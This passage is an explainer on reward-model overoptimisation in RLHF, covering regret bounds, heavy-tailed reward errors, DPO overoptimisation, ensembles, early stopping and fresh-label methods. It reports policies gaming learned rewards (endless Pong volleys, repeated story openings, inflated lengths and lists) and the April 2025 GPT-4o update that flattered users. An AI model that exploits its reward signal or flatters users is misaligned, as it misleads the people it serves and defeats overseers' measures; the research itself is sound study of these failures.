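Whichever is smaller, the budget or the logarithm of the dataset, sets the limit.

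In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is suitable for the prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to their reward, so its average true reward is $\mu$. The aim is to bound the gain over $\mu$.

The first half of the proof ignores the data. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$,

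$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}].$$

Let $Q$ describe the reference policy and $P$ the trained one, and let $f$ be $t$ times the reward above $\mu$. Under the reference policy the reward follows a bell curve, so the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$, and the best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

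The second half does not use the divergence. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which at most $2pM$ are suitable on average. The labels give no information about responses outside the data, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the expected value of $Z$, the amount by which the reward of the best suitable response in the data exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Since $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(\text{reward}-\mu)}$ over the suitable responses in the data, its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives the same expression as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the bound is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

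A developer can nearly reach these limits by picking about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, comparing every pair and choosing the best suitable one that the budget allows. For large budgets and datasets, this method comes within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound, even with Bradley-Terry noise in the labels.

If 1% of responses suit any given prompt, 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats of optimisation, and more can't increase true reward. The theory doesn't imply that more would reduce it, because the ideal reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. These scores are correct on average even for responses chosen because they score highly. Real reward models lack this property, which is why true reward falls with further optimisation instead of levelling off.

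Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

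A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the experiment shows that returns diminish very quickly but barely distinguishes the two formulas. The team also used the gold score to find each peak, so the results describe what a developer who knew exactly when to stop could achieve. The team either picked the best of the sampled responses or reweighted them as an ideal KL-regularised policy would, without training any policies.

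The table applies the $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule to larger datasets, ignoring the constant that the fitted curves add:

| Comparisons | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Increase from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.83 | – |
| 30,000 | 3.21 | 13% |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 11% |
| 3 million | 3.86 | 9% |
| 30 million | 4.15 | 7% |

By this rule, 3,000 comparisons provide 80% of the gain that 300,000 would. This partly explains why modest datasets work. The early comparisons produce most of the improvement over the reference policy, while the billions of comparisons in the worst-case bounds are for getting close to the best policy. But the model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, apart from the crude allowance in $p$. A neural network generalises much more widely than that, which can help or hurt, so the good fit may be partly luck.

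### Rare errors of enormous size

Extreme errors are very rare when errors follow a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when extreme errors are more common. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-cx}$ for every positive $c$. Power laws, which describe many financial losses, have this property.

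If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy earns as much learned reward as one likes at a divergence as close to zero as one likes. To build one, pick a high threshold $t$ and let the policy produce responses that score above it a fraction $c/t$ of the time. Those responses add at least about $c$ to the average score. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}.$$

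With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$ and the divergence settles near $c$. The table compares the two for $c=10$, using as the heavy tail a power law in which the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. The learned reward rises by about 15 in every row for the power law and by about 10 for the exponential tail.

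| Threshold | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

At a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, the policy is almost indistinguishable from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly have changed, even though the learned reward has risen by 15. No KL penalty, however strong, rules out such a policy. A chi-squared penalty like the one Huang's group proposed would be much larger for it.

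The result shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that training would usually find them. Real rewards also can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because a model with a limited response length has only finitely many possible responses. A developer can remove the problem by capping the learned reward, as long as the true reward has no extreme values. The true reward in stock trading does have them, so a trading system trained on a capped reward would learn to ignore the rare gains and losses that matter most.

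Kwa's group examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One, with 1.4 billion parameters, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The other, with 7 billion, gave similarly light-tailed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, though its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The group also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores, but found none whose score made up for how unlikely the chat model was to write it. Stronger searches might find some, and light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

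If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Yet Gao's curves turn down. Kwa's group suggests that the error in those experiments depended on the true reward, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except on middling responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where its error averages zero at every level of true reward and has a standard deviation of 2. A learned score of 8 then requires either a response 8 standard deviations above average or an error of about 4 standard deviations on a middling one. The second is far more common, so selecting for very high scores produces middling responses.

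Kwa's group concludes that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works with flawed rewards. The measurements do suggest that current reward models rarely give ordinary responses wildly inflated scores, which is favourable.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

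As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's PPO curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well as Gao's curve. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, barely overoptimised.

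Within each model size, the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward on held-out comparisons had no clear relationship to the win rate, so it also didn't help predict the fall in win rate. Correcting for summary length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to responses whose probabilities the data don't constrain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two equally often, and each wins one of the dataset's two comparisons between them. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities under the trained policy, so it is lowest whenever the two are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% of the time and the third response, which no labeler has seen, 98% of the time. In a small simulated task with a single comparison,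 DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Stopping early and combining reward models

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, and Gao's evidence suggests that a KL penalty is mostly another form of early stopping. In eight matched pairs of runs, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that policies lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training when the judge gave only a verdict, and 130 when the judge reasoned first. A loss of 130 points means that the gold evaluator would prefer the peak policy to the final one about 68% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of stopping, because the peak is the highest of 47 noisy ratings and is therefore partly high by chance.

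Stopping at the right time also requires a measurement that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. The learned reward can't provide it, since it keeps rising even after true reward starts to fall. A policy can exploit even a gold reward model. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak gold rating began with the same line, a repetition that few readers would consider excellent writing.

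Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They tried the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score resembles the pessimism in the regret theorems, but with five reward functions instead of all those that fit the data.

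With best-of-N sampling at 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, the advantage rose to about 75%. Part of this advantage comes from measuring at 12,500 samples, where single reward models were already past their peak. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods needed a KL coefficient of only 0.01 to prevent the gold score from falling. A single reward model needed 0.2, which reduced its performance considerably.

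Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors.

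On Reddit summaries, the summary that a single reward model picked from 64 samples beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and it didn't remove the errors that all five models shared. After a chat policy was trained on such an ensemble, about 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. A summarisation policy doubled the length of its summaries.

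Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain this by proving that, as an ensemble of independently trained reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that the average of infinitely many such models would produce. The errors vanish in that limit if the average equals the true reward, but if all the models overrate lists, the average does too. For example, if half the variance of each model's error is shared, averaging five models reduces the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%.

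Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can correct shared errors, because it brings in information that none of the reward models had.

### A failure that reached users

Outside measurements can also fail, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update combined a new reward signal from users' clicks with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more flattering.

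The company's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery.

The problem was clear two days after the update reached all users, and OpenAI tried to reduce it that night by changing the model's system prompt. The next day, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

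Unlike OpenAI, Gao et al. could measure the fall in true reward, because their gold reward model was correct by definition. They note that this design leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people want, which was part of the problem at OpenAI. The company published no curve of quality against divergence, and it had changed the reward as well as training on it. The OpenAI episode therefore doesn't show that more training on an unchanged reward would have caused the same harm.

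OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before each launch and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

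## Fresh comparisons during training

The reward models in Gao's experiments stayed fixed while the policies trained against them changed. In many projects, people compare the policy's new outputs during training, and developers refit the reward model to those choices. The new labels cover responses that the policy has learned to favour, whose scores are the most likely to be too high. Bounds for a fixed dataset don't account for this correction.

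### One round of correction

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length and peaks at 300 words. The reference policy writes 100-word and 200-word answers equally often, and labelers prefer the longer answer 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. The reward model extends this pattern, adding one point for every further 100 words.

| Length in words | True reward | Learned reward before fresh labels | Learned reward after |
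|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 | 1.33 | 2 | about 1.3 |
| 400 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 500 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Training on these scores produces a policy that writes 400 words half the time and 500 words the other half. Its average learned reward is 3.5, but its average true reward is 0.5, no better than the reference policy's.

People now compare the new policy's answers with one another. They prefer 400-word answers to 500-word answers 73% of the time, while the reward model predicted 27%. These labels don't show how either length compares with 200 words, so people also compare new answers with old ones. They split evenly between 200-word and 400-word answers, while the reward model predicted they would prefer the longer answer 88% of the time.

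The developer refits the reward model to all the comparisons, which reduces its overestimate of the current policy from 3 to 0. If the reward model fits a smooth curve, it scores a length of 300 words at about 1.3. Further training moves the policy to that length, and the next round of labels tests that estimate.

The correction requires few labels because the new policy often produces the answers that need comparing. If the reference policy wrote a 500-word answer once in 1,000 times, people would have to label about 25,000 of its pairs to see 50 that included one. About 100 pairs from the new policy include 50 that compare a 400-word answer with a 500-word one. At a reward gap of 1, those 50 comparisons are enough to rank the two lengths correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

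Fresh data also limit the coverage ratio. If half the responses in the data come from the current policy, no response can be more than twice as likely under that policy as in the data. The factor $\rho$ in the inequality relating data error to policy error is then at most 2, compared with 10,000 for the policy that always gave the overrated response W. But this limit applies only to the policy whose responses people labeled. Retraining produces a different policy, which may exploit a different error, so the correction may take many rounds.

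Regret can also come from underestimating the benchmark policy, and fresh labels are much less reliable at fixing that. If the reward model wrongly gives 300-word answers a very low score, the policy stops writing them, so labelers don't see them and can't correct the score. Exploration bonuses are meant to prevent this. Chen and colleagues showed that the choice of opponent also matters when the reward range is wide.

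### What happens when the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues tested their method without fresh labels by collecting every comparison at the beginning of training, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. The results were poor, and human mistakes can't explain them because a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

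The group's explanation is that the policy visits different states as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. A policy new to Pong probably loses many more points than it wins, so those clips would contain few examples of scoring.

Their standard method started with clips from an untrained policy, then requested labels at a rate inversely proportional to the elapsed training time, so each doubling of the training time requires the same number of additional labels. This schedule requires far fewer labels than a constant rate would, but errors that appear later can affect training for longer before anyone sees them.

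In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found that a reward model could fail with a new policy even if it had received fresh labels throughout training. They trained policies on nine games, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

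None of the new policies did significantly better than those trained with a changing reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the game score collapsed while the learned reward rose. The earlier labels had corrected the errors the first policy exploited, but the second policy exploited others. With fresh labels, performance sometimes dropped temporarily, but the team found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

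When developers download a finished reward model, its success in training one policy doesn't show that it will remain reliable when they train another.

For language models, people usually provide fresh labels in large batches because updating the models is expensive (*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, 2024). In each round, the current policies write pairs of responses to randomly chosen prompts, people pick the better response in each pair, and developers update the models. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this about once a week and reported that it efficiently improved both their datasets and models (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

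*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that reward models can become badly calibrated at high rewards because developers train them on the initial policy's responses, which mostly earn low rewards. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that repeated rounds of fresh comparisons can significantly improve performance. Each round both adds data and changes their source, so improvement across rounds doesn't by itself show which mattered more. Christiano's test better isolates the effect of when comparisons are collected.

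### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Studies of language models often use "online" in a weaker sense. The policy generates new responses during training, but a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores them. "Offline" methods such as DPO train the policy directly on the old comparisons. Neither approach uses new human judgements, so a difference between their results shows only the value of fresh responses.

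*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of algorithm on four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model labeled the comparisons and evaluated the final policies. Both methods trained 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss function, IPO. The online method first fitted a proxy preference model to the gold labels, then used that model to compare the policy's own responses.

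Both methods overoptimised, but at a given KL divergence the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their peak win rates were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summaries and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured the offline method, because the team tried many settings for it and only one for the online method.

More varied data did not explain most of the gap between online and offline training. Training offline on a shuffled copy of the roughly 128,000 pairs from an online run helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it nearly closed the gap. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm, so the responses only have to come from roughly the current policy.

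Better responses did not help either. Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy barely improved on the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly.

The experiment also shows where fresh labels would be useful. As the online policy moved away from the original data, the proxy agreed with the gold model less and less often on the policy's new responses, and there were no new gold labels to correct the proxy.

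### The coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that the two methods need different coverage. DPO needs a limit on the probability ratio for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{global}}\quad\text{for all }\pi.$$

RLHF with fresh responses needs such a limit, $C_{\text{local}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The regret, including the KL penalty, is of order $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared reward error on the reference policy's responses.

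The difference arises because DPO never samples from the policy it is training, so it can't measure how much probability has moved to responses that no labeler has seen. If the trained policy gives 10% probability to a response that the reference policy never produces, the KL divergence is infinite. But the implicit rewards of the other responses may change by only $\log 0.9$, or about $-0.1$ at $\beta=1$, so the reward error on the data stays small.

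RLHF avoids this if learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy has no divergence, and no other policy can exceed its average learned reward by more than $2R$. A policy that maximises the penalised objective must do at least as well as the reference policy, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20 nats, which is still large. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence allows exponentially large probability ratios, so $C_{\text{local}}$ may be huge. Language models also rarely give a response zero probability, so in practice DPO's divergence is more likely to be large than infinite.

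To test the explanation, the team created HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on fresh, unlabeled responses. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced its divergence from 69 to 49 nats. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so a missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap.

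Song and colleagues also explain why DPO can make both responses in a comparison less likely, as Tang and colleagues observed. Suppose three responses start with equal probabilities and have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the second has a reward 1 higher than the first, a policy whose log probabilities are linear in these features, at $\beta=1$, gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The two compared responses both fall from one third, while the third gains although nobody compared it. This is correct if the true reward is also linear in the features, but may be a serious mistake if it isn't.

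### Why fit a reward model first?

Neither fitting a separate reward model nor having it judge new responses adds information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, proves that under ideal conditions, training with a reward model produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preference data. If the reward model can represent the reward functions implicit in the available policies and no others, both methods choose from the same functions by maximum likelihood. Perfect optimisation then turns the chosen reward function back into the policy that direct fitting would choose. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policies that best fit the data to be available.

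In practice, ordinary DPO and an online version produced clearly different results. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, scored them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same human comparisons, loss function and settings. GPT-4o judged their summaries against human ones, and the table shows average win rates over three runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
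|---|---|---|
| Example summaries only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, from the example-trained policy | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The researchers favour the explanation that judging outputs is simpler to learn than generating them. Someone can recognise a good summary without being able to write one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Fitting a reward model first finds a fairly simple scoring function, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well on it. The search therefore covers only policies that are optimal for simple reward functions, while DPO has to search among all policies.

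They tested several rival explanations:

- **Better regularisation.** Both methods used the same kind of penalty, but the gap remained.
- **Easier optimisation.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO should have made a good policy easier to find, but it raised win rates by only 0.4 to 0.5 points.
- **Better use of varied data.** The researchers replaced the human data with pairs from the example-trained policy, labeled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still raised the DPO policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.
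- **Better generalisation.** Reward models did predict held-out choices better than DPO's implicit rewards, and picked better summaries from new samples. But this leaves open why they generalise better after starting from the same network and training on the same data.

The fresh responses can't contain new human preferences, which counts against the idea that they are valuable in themselves. Differences in reward variance can't explain the gap either, because online DPO uses only the ranking of responses.

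One result suggests that the source of the responses still matters. With the narrower GPT-4o data, online DPO from the example-trained policy won 58.8% of comparisons, only 2 points more than ordinary DPO. The difference was 6.4 points with the human data, whose responses came from many policies. The labels also came from a different source, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the responses.

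Two other experiments supported the favoured explanation. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. The researchers also predicted that online training would lose its advantage if generating were no harder than judging. For two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary, online DPO changed the overlap score from 0.354 to 0.352.

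The result for the second prediction has another possible explanation. A reward model has no access to the wording of a hidden summary, so its scores may have been too poor to improve any policy. The hypothesis fits the results better than its rivals, but neither experiment directly measured how complex judging and generating are.

### When each approach wins

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses cases where the reward model or policy can't represent the ideal solution, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Its version of online DPO receives true preferences between newly sampled responses.

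| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the ideal policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the ideal policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not, even with fresh labels |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the ideal policy; RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either can win; if both represent the same reward functions, they tie, and online DPO can beat both |

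The last row shows why it matters which responses are compared. Suppose a reward model can give only a fixed number of points per 100 words. It learns to reward length if it is trained on comparisons of 100-word with 200-word responses, but to penalise length if the comparisons are of 400 with 500 words. With an equal mixture, it learns no preference about length. A linear reward can't fit the preferences at every length, but fresh labels can make it fit near the lengths that the current policy produces.

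With limited data, a simple reward favours RLHF over DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a suitable reward-learning method achieves order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. If 10 of 4,000 features matter and $n$ is 10,000, these bounds are 0.40 and 0.09, ignoring constants. Above about 193,000 comparisons, the lower bound for DPO falls below the upper bound for RLHF, so the result no longer proves that RLHF has an advantage.

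Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear reward functions and simple policies. Ignoring coverage and the regret added by the KL penalty, RLHF's regret after $n$ comparisons is of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$, where $d_R$ is the number of reward features. DPO's is of order $d_P/(\beta n)$, where $d_P$ is the number of policy features. Choosing $\beta$ to balance DPO's errors gives a regret of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. If the policy needs ten times as many features as the reward function, DPO needs about ten times as many comparisons as RLHF for the same accuracy.

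At a fixed $\beta$, DPO's bound falls faster than RLHF's as data accumulate, although Wu and colleagues later proved a similarly fast rate for RLHF. DPO also has the advantage when the reward model can't represent the true reward but the policy can represent the ideal policy. In that case, Nika and colleagues show that reducing $\beta$ as the dataset grows can remove an error from DPO's bound that stays constant in their bound for RLHF.

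### What fresh labels cannot correct

Repeated labeling is expensive. Ten rounds of 5,000 comparisons would require most of the labor that went into Stiennon's dataset. *RLHF Deciphered* describes the repeated process as effective but costly and slow. Many developers therefore collect few new labels, and Rufus-Air's developers collected none.

Between rounds, the reward model stays fixed, so the policy can overoptimise it just as it would with a fixed dataset. Smaller policy changes between rounds reduce this risk. In the length example, asking for labels when the policy first reached 300 words would have exposed an overestimate of 0.67 instead of 3. A KL penalty therefore complements fresh labels by limiting how far errors can grow before people check them.

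Random samples of the policy's responses reveal behaviour that training has made common. They seldom include rare failures, so finding these failures takes a deliberate search.

Labelers may also share the reward model's mistakes, such as a bias towards long answers, in which case each new round of labels strengthens them.

Ibarz and colleagues saw a related problem when people supplied the labels instead of a program. The labelers preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in particular directions, perhaps hoping to guide it, but the learned rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Human feedback was clearly worse than the program's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, although people kept providing labels throughout training.
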